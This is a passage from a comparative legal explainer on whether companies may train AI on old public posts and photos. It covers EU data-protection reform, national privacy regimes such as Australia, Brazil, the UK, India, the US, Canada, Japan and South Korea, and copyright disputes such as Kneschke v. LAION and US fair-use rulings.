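The May draft still left the clause out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland took over the chair in July, and a draft leaked in September brought the clause back as Article 88bis. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions, ETUCE complained that the new version had lost the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that by 2 October the Irish chair had added a reference to Article 21 at some governments' request. Spain, Bulgaria,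 Latvia and Estonia still objected to the clause.

Under the version the Council adopted, companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI based on legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies must still weigh that interest against people's interests, because Article 6(1)(f) requires it, and that the right to object applies to all AI processing, whatever the legal ground. But this is the ordinary right in Article 21, so the friend would have to give reasons after all.

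The Commission had also proposed an exception that would let AI developers process special category data, and the Council kept a narrower version. Such data may end up in a training set incidentally, but a company may not collect them on purpose. If it finds any, it must delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from other companies. This would give Meta a clearer basis than the Cologne court's narrow reading of the prohibition. It would also require Meta to act on a sensitive caption it found, even if the friend never complained.

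The omnibus could change the compatibility test too. The GDPR already treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, and the April draft would have confirmed that research needs no further compatibility test. A developer might therefore describe its training as research, as Scatter Lab did in Seoul. The definition described in the Council note requires independence, a contribution to the public interest and results that others can verify. A company training a commercial image generator on holiday photos would struggle to meet it.

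noyb's main charge concerns old data. noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the Council's decision, argues that companies could use nearly everything they have gathered over the past decades, including "data entered decades ago, for example in chats or on social media". It would not matter whether the person had ever been a customer of an AI company. Schrems called this "digital expropriation". The group also argues that the safeguards in Article 88bis add nothing, because the duties it mentions apply to all processing anyway.

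noyb is right that the clause has no date limit and that its safeguards mostly repeat existing law. Its claim that companies would automatically have an overriding interest goes further than Cornelißen's account of the text, in which each company must still carry out the balance. The dispute is really about how regulators and judges would strike that balance after lawmakers had named AI training as a legitimate interest. ETUCE fears that they would presume training to be valuable to society and tilt the result against the individual. That seems a realistic worry in close cases. A judge who doubts whether a 2009 photo passes the test would find it easier to approve its use if the GDPR mentioned AI training by name.

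Supporters of the change say legal uncertainty has done harm. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, considers the Commission's clause a gain because doubts about the legal ground had hindered European AI development. EAIF (2026), an AI industry group, writes that these doubts had led European companies to train models outside the EU, without benefiting the people whose data they used. It argues that Article 88c would not create an exception for AI, because the balancing test and the right to object would remain. CIPL (2025), a policy centre that works with companies on privacy, argues that legitimate interest is often the most appropriate ground for training in any case.

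This argument is hard to reconcile with the Council's own note from April. If regulators already accept legitimate interest, the clause changes little and can't bring much new investment. If it does make companies markedly safer, it must change the outcome of some balancing tests. Supporters can answer that many start-ups can't afford lawyers to work through a Board opinion, and a plain sentence in the law would help them. noyb expects the gains to go to American companies, because most of their European competitors lack their data and capital. That seems likely for old posts, since a start-up founded in 2024 doesn't have an archive from 2009, as Meta does.

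Reports conflict on whether Germany supported the Council's position. noyb writes that the Council approved the text with Germany's support, and Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, an investigation for the campaign group LobbyControl, says that German backing helped restore the weakened rules. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the position, together with Austria and Estonia. The Council doesn't normally publish how each government voted on a negotiating position, so there is no official tally.

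Both accounts can be true, because the governments voted on the whole package, not just the AI clause. Germany had asked for looser rules on AI than the Irish draft offered, according to noyb's *KI* (2026), and had held up an earlier vote to propose exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether. It reportedly objected to the final text over trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. Austria had similar complaints. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026) mentions trade secrets and access to industrial data. Most plausibly, Germany favoured the AI clause and voted against the package for other reasons. Of the three, only Estonia had openly opposed the clause.

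The Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, has ruled out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Ströbele Romero reports that they are working through more than 1,500 amendments.

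## Which countries require opt-in, opt-out or neither?

Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have different rules on old public posts, but none clearly requires explicit consent before a company trains on every such post. Australia and Canada require consent by default but allow some uses without it. Brazil, the UK and South Korea let companies rely on legitimate interest, which has led to opt-outs in Brazil and the UK. India's new law and most American state laws largely exclude what people have made public themselves, so they require neither opt-in nor opt-out for those posts.

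The table covers a network that trains on its own users' public posts. The entry for India describes duties that have not started yet.

| Country | Legal ground for training on old posts | What the user can do | Who enforces it | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Consent, or a related use that people would reasonably expect | Delete posts or make them private; Meta offered no opt-out in 2024 | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | Draft privacy bill, August 2026 |
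| Brazil | Legitimate interest | Object | National data protection authority (ANPD) | ANPD let Meta resume training, August 2024 |
| Canada | Consent, which can be implied | Withdraw consent or complain | Federal and provincial privacy commissioners | Bill C-36, June 2026 |
| India | None needed for what people made public themselves; otherwise consent or a listed use | Nothing for their own public posts; withdraw consent for other data | Data Protection Board | Rules of November 2025 |
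| Japan | The purpose the company announced, or consent for an unrelated one | Ask the company to stop an unlawful use | Personal Information Protection Commission | Reform plan, January 2026 |
| South Korea | Consent, or a legitimate interest that clearly outweighs people's rights | Ask the company to suspend the use | Personal Information Protection Commission | Guidance on generative AI, August 2025 |
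| United Kingdom | Legitimate interest | Object | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
| United States | Usually none needed for public posts | Delete posts or make them private | State attorneys general, California's privacy agency, the FTC | Connecticut disclosure rule, July 2026 |

### Meta at the Australian Senate

*Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024) reports that an Australian Senate committee on AI questioned Meta's global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, on 11 September 2024. Senator Tony Sheldon wanted to know if the company's AI products drew on Australians' posts dating back to 2007, and she answered, "we have not done that". She replied "Correct" when Senator David Shoebridge then said that Meta had taken the photos and text of every public Facebook and Instagram post since 2007,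 unless the user had deliberately made them private.

The oldest posts date from 2007, but the training came later. According to ACS, the Australian Computer Society, Meta said in 2023 that it was already training generative AI on public posts. Claybaugh's answer covered only posts that were still public, so someone who hid an album in 2015 had kept it out, but hiding one after the hearing could only prevent future use. *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that she confirmed that making an account private would not restore privacy over what Meta had already taken.

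Meta did not use accounts belonging to people under 18. But when Sheldon asked about public photos of his own children on his account, Claybaugh acknowledged that Meta would use them. She could not say what happened to the old posts of people who had opened accounts as minors and had since turned 18. A 15-year-old who joined Facebook in 2009 was about 30 by the time of the hearing, so this uncertainty could affect a large part of the early archive.

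Brookes reports in *Meta admits scraping Australian users’ posts to train AI* that Meta offered Australians no opt-out from training because no law there required one. Meta's Claybaugh described the European opt-out as a response to "a very specific legal framework" and said Meta would comply if Australia adopted the same controls. Meta's representatives accepted that users weren't reading the 20,000-word privacy policy that described the training. Shoebridge argued that people who left posts public years ago could not consent to AI training retroactively. Claybaugh replied that Meta filtered out personal information and that calling the practice unethical was "a subjective determination".

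### What Australian law already required

Claybaugh was right that Australians had no general right to object like the one in the GDPR. But Australia's Privacy Act 1988 may have been stricter, because a company that collected personal information for one purpose needs consent to use it for another, unless an exception applies. The exception most relevant to AI training applies only if the person would reasonably expect the new use and that use is related to the original purpose.

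Australia's national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), gives an example very close to Meta's case in its *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models*. A social media company has collected posts since 2010 to run its service. In 2024 it rewrites its privacy policy, then trains a language model on all the posts and licenses the model to other businesses. The OAIC would not permit this if it is too loosely connected to running the service and users would not have expected it when they posted. The OAIC adds that a new privacy policy is generally not enough to change what people expect about information a company already holds.

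The Australian exception does not cover a use that people could not reasonably expect, however useful it is. This is stricter than the Cologne court's ruling, which let Meta's interest prevail even where people had not expected training.

The OAIC distinguishes between improving a service and selling a model outside it, and regards only the latter as hard to justify. Meta could argue that its models improve Facebook and Instagram, and so serve the purpose for which people joined. But Claybaugh told the senators that Meta collected the data to provide tools that could be "deployed and built on by many people". That describes a product for outsiders, which makes Meta's argument harder to sustain.

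The OAIC suggests that the company in its example could seek consent by telling users about the plan and giving them an easy way to remove their posts and enough time to do it. This amounts to an opt-out, because if the woman with the holiday photo never saw the notice, the company would go ahead as though she had agreed. But the OAIC also warns developers in the same guidance not to treat a failure to object as consent. The guidance is also only a regulator's reading of the Act, and a court could take a more generous view of what people expect.

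For pictures, the OAIC goes further than European regulators. It treats a photo as sensitive information if it clearly implies someone's race or health, and developers generally need a person's consent to collect sensitive information about them. This would cover scraping recognisable profile pictures that allow such inferences. The OAIC also reminds developers that someone else may have uploaded the information. On this reading, a person who appears in a friend's beach photo has a stronger claim in Australia than in Germany, where an ordinary photo of a face does not count as biometric data.

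### Australia's draft bill

The Australian government responded to the Senate inquiry in April 2026, promising a modernised Privacy Act. It also confirmed that it was not considering a copyright exemption for text and data mining (Australian Government, 2026). It published a draft privacy bill on 31 August and took comments until 18 September. In *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the Attorney-General's Department promised that companies could no longer justify using information "for purposes Australians would never expect".

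The draft is less categorical. Its consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform*, describes replacing the present rules on collection, use and disclosure with a single test of whether a company's handling of personal information is fair and reasonable. According to Ford, in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, the test would consider reasonable expectations, the sensitivity of the information, the risk of harm and whether the use is proportionate. No single factor would decide the outcome. This could weaken protection for old posts, because a platform that now has to show that people would have expected training could instead argue that its safeguards make up for the fact that they didn't.

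The draft might also weaken the protection of photos. A company would not count as collecting sensitive information merely because someone could infer it from what the company holds. The department's example is a halal meal order, which would become sensitive only when a business used it to infer the customer's religion. By the same reasoning, a developer could collect the beach photo without consent, as long as it never used the photo to infer anyone's race or health. The collection would still have to be fair and reasonable.

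The draft's standard for consent favours the people who posted. Consent would have to be current and specific, which the department says would guard against agreement to "undefined future uses". An earlier consent may no longer count if circumstances have materially changed, and pre-ticked boxes would probably not be enough. Consent given with a click in 2009 is therefore very unlikely to meet the standard. But the draft would require consent mainly for collecting sensitive information and for trading personal information. A network that sold its archive to an AI developer might need consent under the trading rule, while one that trained its own model on the same posts might not.

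The bill would also let people ask large platforms to erase their information, except where this is technically impossible or infeasible. It was still an exposure draft when the consultation closed, and Attorney-General's Department officials said it was subject to further government consideration.

Changes for children are closer. Australia must register a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026, though it may take effect later. According to Mallesons' *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026), the draft code would require time-limited consent for secondary uses of a child's information, from a parent if the child is under 15. Children could also ask a service to destroy their information. These rules fit a teenager's own account better than the case Sheldon had asked about, a photo on a parent's account. The OAIC has gained more power to enforce such rules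 since the hearing, and on 3 December 2026 it announced its first infringement and compliance notices under new powers (OAIC, 2026).

### Brazil's order against Meta

Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, quickly obtained an opt-out from Meta. Meta's new privacy policy, which covered AI training on public posts, took effect there on 26 June 2024. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop the training, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. Meta then withdrew some of its generative AI tools from the country.

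Brazilian law allows companies to use public data for new purposes if those purposes are legitimate and specific and people keep their rights. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, doubted that legitimate interest could justify Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts, because photos and posts can reveal sensitive facts, which companies cannot process on that ground. The ANPD also found that Meta explained the change poorly, made it too hard to object and did not adequately protect children.

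The ANPD reasoned that people had generally shared posts to keep in touch with friends, their community or businesses they liked. In its preliminary view, they would not necessarily have expected Meta to use everything, including posts from many years earlier, to train systems that did not exist when they posted.

The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August 2024, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and wait 30 days after the notices before training. It also had to exclude under-18s' accounts until the ANPD finished its wider investigation.

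These conditions addressed the poor explanation and the difficult form. They could not resolve the ANPD's most distinctive objection, which concerned what people had expected in 2009. Like the Cologne court, the ANPD in effect accepted a chance to object as a substitute for that expectation.

### Meta and LinkedIn in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU, so a company there can also rely on legitimate interest, and users can object. Meta paused its British training plans in June 2024 after questions from the ICO, the privacy regulator. At the time, Meta intended to resume after answering them, according to GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data*.

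In September 2024 Meta announced that it would go ahead with the training in Britain, after simplifying the objection form and giving people longer to use it. The ICO welcomed the changes but stressed that it had not approved the training and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law. British users could opt out, but whether Meta could lawfully use their old posts remained undecided.

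In the same month, users noticed that LinkedIn, which is owned by Microsoft, had switched on by default a setting that let it train generative AI on their data. The setting applied to members in Britain but not to those in the EU or Switzerland. On 20 September the ICO announced that LinkedIn had suspended training on British members' data while the two held talks.

British and EU law on this point were almost identical, so the wording of the law can't explain why LinkedIn treated British and EU users differently. More likely, the company expected less trouble from the British regulator. If so, a user's protection depends partly on how likely the local regulator is to act.

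The pause lasted a little over a year. From 3 November 2025, LinkedIn extended its training to members in the UK, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis in Europe and again left the setting on by default. The Dutch privacy regulator urged members to opt out before that date, warning that LinkedIn wanted to use data going back to 2003, which people had shared without foreseeing AI training.

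A CV is a harder case than a beach photo because its owner posted it for strangers, especially employers, to read. A tool that matches candidates with jobs is close to that purpose, while a general writing assistant is further from it. The setting did not let members accept one use and refuse the other.

The UK has since passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which could help developers. It confirms that scientific research can be commercial and lets companies reuse personal data for research without a separate compatibility test. A platform that described its training as research would still need a legal ground.

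### India's exemption for public posts

On its face, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 is an opt-in law. A company needs either consent or one of the "legitimate uses" listed in section 7, which include medical emergencies and some employment purposes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) covers the two grounds separately. The list is closed and doesn't mention AI training. Unlike Europe's similarly named "legitimate interest" ground, it doesn't let a company justify other uses by showing that its own interests outweigh those of its users.

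For a private album, this would normally mean asking again. The Act lets companies keep using data under consent given before it took effect, provided they send a notice and stop if the person withdraws consent. But this preserves only the original permission, which for a 2009 album would not include AI training.

The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. Its example is a woman who blogs her views and makes her personal data available on social media. So the rule that looks strictest in the comparison does not protect the most common kind of old post. The exemption has no date limit and does not depend on what the writer expected.

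The Act protects the friend in the holiday photo more than the woman who posted it. He did not publish the picture, so the exemption doesn't cover information about him, and a company would need his consent unless a listed use or another exemption applied. A developer might try to use the Act's exemption for research and statistics, which is subject to government standards. In practice, a company filtering billions of images can't easily tell which people posted their own pictures.

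Most of this is not yet in force. India's government issued the rules for the Act in November 2025, and the provisions on the Data Protection Board took effect immediately. The main duties, including those on consent, were scheduled for May 2027. Until then, India has only older rules on sensitive data such as passwords, health records and biometrics, and those do not cover information freely available to the public.

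### The United States and its state laws

Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. Around twenty states have passed general privacy laws, which typically let residents see and delete their data and opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising. These laws generally exclude publicly available information, so hardly any of these rights apply to old public posts.

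California's law does not protect information that people have made public themselves, or information released by someone they shared it with if they didn't restrict it to a specific audience. The friend could therefore lose protection there if he knew about the photo and set no limits on who could see it. In India he keeps his protection because he did not publish the photo himself.

Posts that were never public get more protection. California's privacy regulations require a company to use personal information in ways consumers would reasonably expect, or to get their consent. A social network that trained an image generator on friends-only albums from 2009 would have trouble meeting that standard. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and courts have applied this to scans made from photos. Training an image generator doesn't necessarily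 involve such a scan, so the law doesn't protect everyone whose face is in a dataset.

Newer state laws deal with AI training directly, but mostly by requiring disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Neither law gives residents a way to refuse, so they have to rely on the platform's own settings or on the FTC showing that the company misled them.

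### Canada, Japan and South Korea

Canada's federal privacy law (PIPEDA) requires consent, though companies can sometimes infer it. Its exception for publicly available information is much narrower than the American ones. In 2021, Canadian privacy commissioners refused to apply that exception to photos that Clearview AI had taken from social media. On that reading, an outside developer would need consent to use the holiday photo even though anybody could look at it.

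A court in Alberta cast doubt on this position in May 2025, in a case that Clearview brought over the province's privacy law. The judge held that requiring consent for everything on the public internet restricted freedom of expression too much, since the requirement would also cover ordinary search engines. He widened the exception for public information. The ruling concerns Alberta's law rather than PIPEDA, but an AI developer elsewhere in Canada could make the same constitutional argument. In February 2025, the federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into X's use of Canadians' posts to train AI, which raises the question of whether a platform needs consent from its own users.

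The Canadian government introduced a replacement for PIPEDA, Bill C-36, on 15 June 2026. It includes a right to request deletion and higher standards for children's data, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reports fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue, while Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent. They may be describing different kinds of violation. The privacy commissioner would not enforce the law, which Parliament Audit doesn't expect to take effect until about 2030. By then developers could have trained several more generations of models on the same posts.

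Japan allows a company to use personal data only for the purposes it has announced. The company can change those purposes without consent only if the new purpose is reasonably related to the old one. A platform whose 2009 policy mentioned only running a photo service would have difficulty showing that training a commercial image generator meets that test. Japan also normally requires consent to acquire sensitive information, unless the person has published it. In January 2026, its privacy commission proposed relaxing the consent rules for producing statistics, a category that would include some AI development. The proposal covered sharing personal data with other companies and collecting sensitive information that is already public. The reasoning is that such work is meant to find general patterns and does not single anyone out.

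In guidance published in July 2024, South Korea's privacy commission accepted legitimate interest as a legal ground for training AI on public data. The Korean test is stricter in its wording than the European one, because the company's interest must clearly outweigh people's rights. In August 2025 the commission added guidance on generative AI, which also covers companies that reuse their own customers' data. These companies must consider how closely training relates to the purpose for which they collected the data, and may need a new legal ground. The Scatter Lab decision is still a warning against relying on a vague line in a privacy policy instead.

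### One photo, several levels of protection

Meta has the same kinds of public posts from users in all these countries and the same interest in training on them. In 2024, Europeans could object by filling in a form, and Brazilians got a simpler form after their regulator intervened. An Australian who wanted to keep a 2009 photo out of future training had to delete it or make it visible only to friends. When Lazzaro asked about the difference, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the right to object depends on "where people live".

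Meta gave users the control that local law or a local regulator required. It had already built the objection form, so the cost of offering it more widely can't explain why Australians didn't get it. Meta might lose some data if more people could object, and Claybaugh argued that large amounts of data make models safer and less biased. But Meta accepted that loss in Europe, where far more people could object than in Australia.

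The division by country also fails when a post includes people from different countries. If the woman lives in Sydney and her friend lives in Berlin, he has a right to object under the GDPR, but the photo is in an Australian account and he may not know it exists. Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne told Brookes that Meta may have broken European law if it trained on pictures of Europeans that Australians had posted.

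## What if someone other than the platform copied the content?

A developer who scrapes the holiday photo from the open web has no agreement with the woman who posted it. The licence she gave the network doesn't cover the developer unless the network passed it on. So whether the developer may copy the picture depends mainly on copyright law. In the European Union a developer may copy public material for training unless the owner has refused in a form that software can read. The United States has no such rule, and its courts decide case by case whether the copying is fair use.

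If the woman took the picture herself using the camera's timer, she automatically owns the copyright. German law protects even a casual snapshot for 50 years after publication, so her rights in a photo from 2009 last there until the end of 2059.

### Europe's exception for text and data mining

Downloading a picture makes a copy, which normally requires the owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to find things like patterns and correlations. Article 3 covers universities and other research organisations, and owners can't opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that train commercial models.

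Article 4 requires the developer to have lawful access to the work. In Finland's version of the rule, this includes anything freely available online, according to *Text and data mining for AI training*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The holiday photo meets this condition if the woman posted it publicly, but a developer who got past a friends-only setting would not have lawful access. The developer also can't rely on Article 4 if the owner has reserved the right to mine the work, though for online content the reservation has to be machine-readable. The German version, quoted in English in Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), also requires developers to delete their copies once they no longer need them for mining.

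A reservation works as an opt-out. According to Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, a site usually makes one by blocking named AI crawlers in its robots.txt file, adding a line such as "ai-train=no", or using a protocol designed for data-mining reservations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to identify and respect these reservations. That duty has applied to new models since August 2025.

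The directive's definition is broad, and lawmakers in 2024 evidently thought that it covered training, because the AI Act refers to Article 4 in its rules for AI models. Critics object that the lawmakers of 2019 were thinking of software that extracts facts from documents and never considered models that produce new texts and pictures. The dispute over *Fantasia* raised the same problem about a contract.

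### Content older than the opt-out

The woman posted her photo ten years before the directive existed, and EU countries had until June 2021 to adopt it. A website in 2009 could already use robots.txt to keep crawlers out, but the EU had no mining exception to opt out of. The site's owner would also have had little idea which crawlers to name. OpenAI, for example, didn't publish the name of its crawler, GPTBot, until August 2023. Blocking every crawler would have removed the site from search engines.

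Article 4 still covers the photo, because the directive applies to every work that was in copyright in June 2021. Developers immediately gained permission to mine decades of old content, but an owner's refusal takes effect only once it is machine-readable. The woman can't add a machine-readable refusal herself, because the network controls its robots.txt file. Lawenda notes that site owners often don't hold the rights to what they publish, and few sites opt out of mining.

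A reservation may also come after the copying. Suppose the network adds one in 2026, and a developer then trains on a Common Crawl archive from 2014 that contains the photo. The directive doesn't specify which date counts. The woman could argue that the developer makes a new copy by downloading the archive, and so must check for reservations then. The developer could answer that the archive shows only how the page looked in 2014, and that nobody can revisit billions of addresses, many of which no longer work.

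Her reading fits the text better, since Article 4 permits acts of copying and each new copy should have to meet its conditions. It would be hard to enforce, though. The EU's code of practice for AI models, which several large developers have signed, deals with reservations mainly at the moment of crawling. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for a European Commission consultation, criticizes the lack of an agreed standard for reservations and proposes an EU registry of opt-outs. If the registry listed works and not just web pages, a developer could check an old archive against it.

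### Kneschke v. LAION

A German dispute about one photograph has tested several of these points. Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, offered his pictures through a stock photo agency. In 2021 LAION, the German non-profit that built LAION-5B, downloaded one of them from the agency's website. LAION's software checked whether the picture matched its description, and LAION then added only the picture's web address and description to its dataset.

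The agency's terms prohibited "automated programs" from scraping or downloading its content. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* adds that the same plain-language ban appeared in the website's source code. Kneschke argued that this was a valid reservation and asked the court to forbid the copying. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim because it found that LAION was doing scientific research. The court did not decide whether the general exception also applied.

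On 10 December 2025 Hamburg's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, upheld the result (case 5 U 104/24). According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the judges held that LAION could rely on the general mining exception. They accepted that the agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own, because he had used the agency to market his pictures. But the reservation on the website was not machine-readable at the time of the download, so LAION was free to ignore it.

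The ruling makes plain-language objections nearly useless for copies from that period. If the woman had written "please don't copy this picture" in her caption, any person would have understood her, but under the Hamburg reasoning a scraper in 2021 could still have copied the photo. Courts in Hamburg and Amsterdam had already disagreed about whether a reservation should address people or machines, as Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* describes. The appeal court's treatment of the agency helps her more, because it suggests that a host's reservation can protect the people whose work it displays, although a social network doesn't market its users' photos for them as an agency does.

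The appeal court also agreed that LAION was doing research. It reasoned that building the dataset was a methodical, verifiable step towards later knowledge. It did not matter that companies could use the dataset too, because no company had a decisive influence over LAION. Critics worry that a company could let a non-profit collect content that the company itself could not. The risk is smaller with a table of addresses like LAION's, because a company that uses it to download the pictures must respect any reservation it finds then, unless the company qualifies as a research organisation.

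Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 3 September 2026 (I ZR 281/25). The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that Koch limited the case to the making of the dataset, regardless of any later training. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining because it produced the information that the picture and text matched.

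LAION's answer seems stronger, since the directive's definition sets no minimum amount and the software repeated the comparison billions of times. The argument about machine-readability is more evenly balanced. The court had not ruled by 5 December 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the decision date. The judges may then refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice instead of settling the case.

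### The first AI case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice already has a related case, brought by Like Company, a Hungarian news site operator, against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to advise the judges before they rule, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, which is summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He added, for completeness, that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works.

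*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the limits Szpunar set. Developers may not take works from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers, and they must respect reservations. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid reservation. He thinks that even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. On this view, the agency's ban could have been ineffective in 2021 but be effective today, even on an unchanged page, because software has become better at processing text. That would help the owner only against copies that developers make from now on.

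The opinion doesn't bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. Szpunar also warned, in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. He pointed owners who want to know whether a developer respected their reservation to the training data summary that the AI Act requires. The summary describes datasets and major sources, so the woman would be unlikely to find one photo in it.

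The exception may not cover everything a finished model retains. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, whose models had memorised song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court saw memorisation as a lasting copy that served no mining purpose. This reasoning could help any owner whose work a model can reproduce, though few ordinary posters could prove that a model can reproduce their posts.

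### Fair use in the United States

American judges weigh four factors when they decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character. No factor depends directly on what the owner expected when she published, and the law has no opt-out that developers must respect, so a post from 2009 gets no special treatment for its age.

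Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training two days apart in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude chatbot. Judge William Alsup called training on their books "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites for a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use.

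In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the 13 authors had presented too little evidence. He reasoned that a model could fill the market with competing books and reduce sales of the originals, even if it never repeated a sentence from them. He wrote that training without permission would therefore be illegal in many circumstances. The two judges disagreed most about this argument. Alsup thought that copyright law doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition, any more than it protects them from competition by well-taught students.

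Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The payment was for how Anthropic had obtained the books, not for training on them. Scraping a public post is different because the copy comes from the site where the author posted it, not from a pirate library.

The first appeal ruling came on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a rival search tool on material derived from these headnotes. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware held that the headnotes were copyrightable and that ROSS had infringed them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court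 protected sentences too close to the law itself, which nobody can own. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* quotes the court's description of the dispute, which was about a competing product.

The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't contradict the two from California. But it strengthens the position of owners whose material a developer uses to build a direct substitute. The ruling might help a website with twenty years of expert product reviews if somebody trained a reviewing service on them. The woman with the holiday photo doesn't sell pictures, so she would struggle to show that an image generator had taken customers from her.

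She could instead argue that she lost a licensing fee for training. Both California judges refused to count this kind of loss, because an owner is entitled to the fee only if the use needs permission. The U.S. Copyright Office disagreed in its May 2025 report, which counts lost licensing income where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. Some social networks sell access to their users' posts, but the money goes to the network, and one old photo would be worth very little in such a sale.

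### Why ordinary posters rarely sue

American copyright exists without registration, but the owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing. Hardly anyone registers a beach photo or a restaurant review. To recover statutory damages or lawyers' fees, the owner must have registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Statutory damages are usually between $750 and $30,000 per work and don't require proof of loss.

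If the woman registered her photo now, she could sue a developer who copied it in 2024, but only for her actual loss and any profit she could trace to the photo. Both are probably close to nothing, and the lawsuit would cost far more. Registration would give her a better claim against a different developer who copied the photo afterwards, but she would still have to find out about the copying and defeat a fair use defence.

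The Anthropic settlement covered only books that had been registered in time, which is one reason millions of downloaded copies led to payments for fewer than half a million works. Registration would be an obstacle to a group lawsuit over old forum posts too. Many posts are also too short or too factual for strong copyright protection, and some have none.

A social network can't easily sue in its users' place when someone else copies their posts. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge dismissed X's claims over the scraping and sale of public posts. Although X had the money and motive to sue, the judge held that it couldn't use state contract law to control the copying of material whose copyright belonged to its users. Those users can object under copyright law but have little reason to sue. Publishers and stock photo agencies, which often have the rights as well as the money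 and motive, will probably continue to bring most of the cases.

### Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and India

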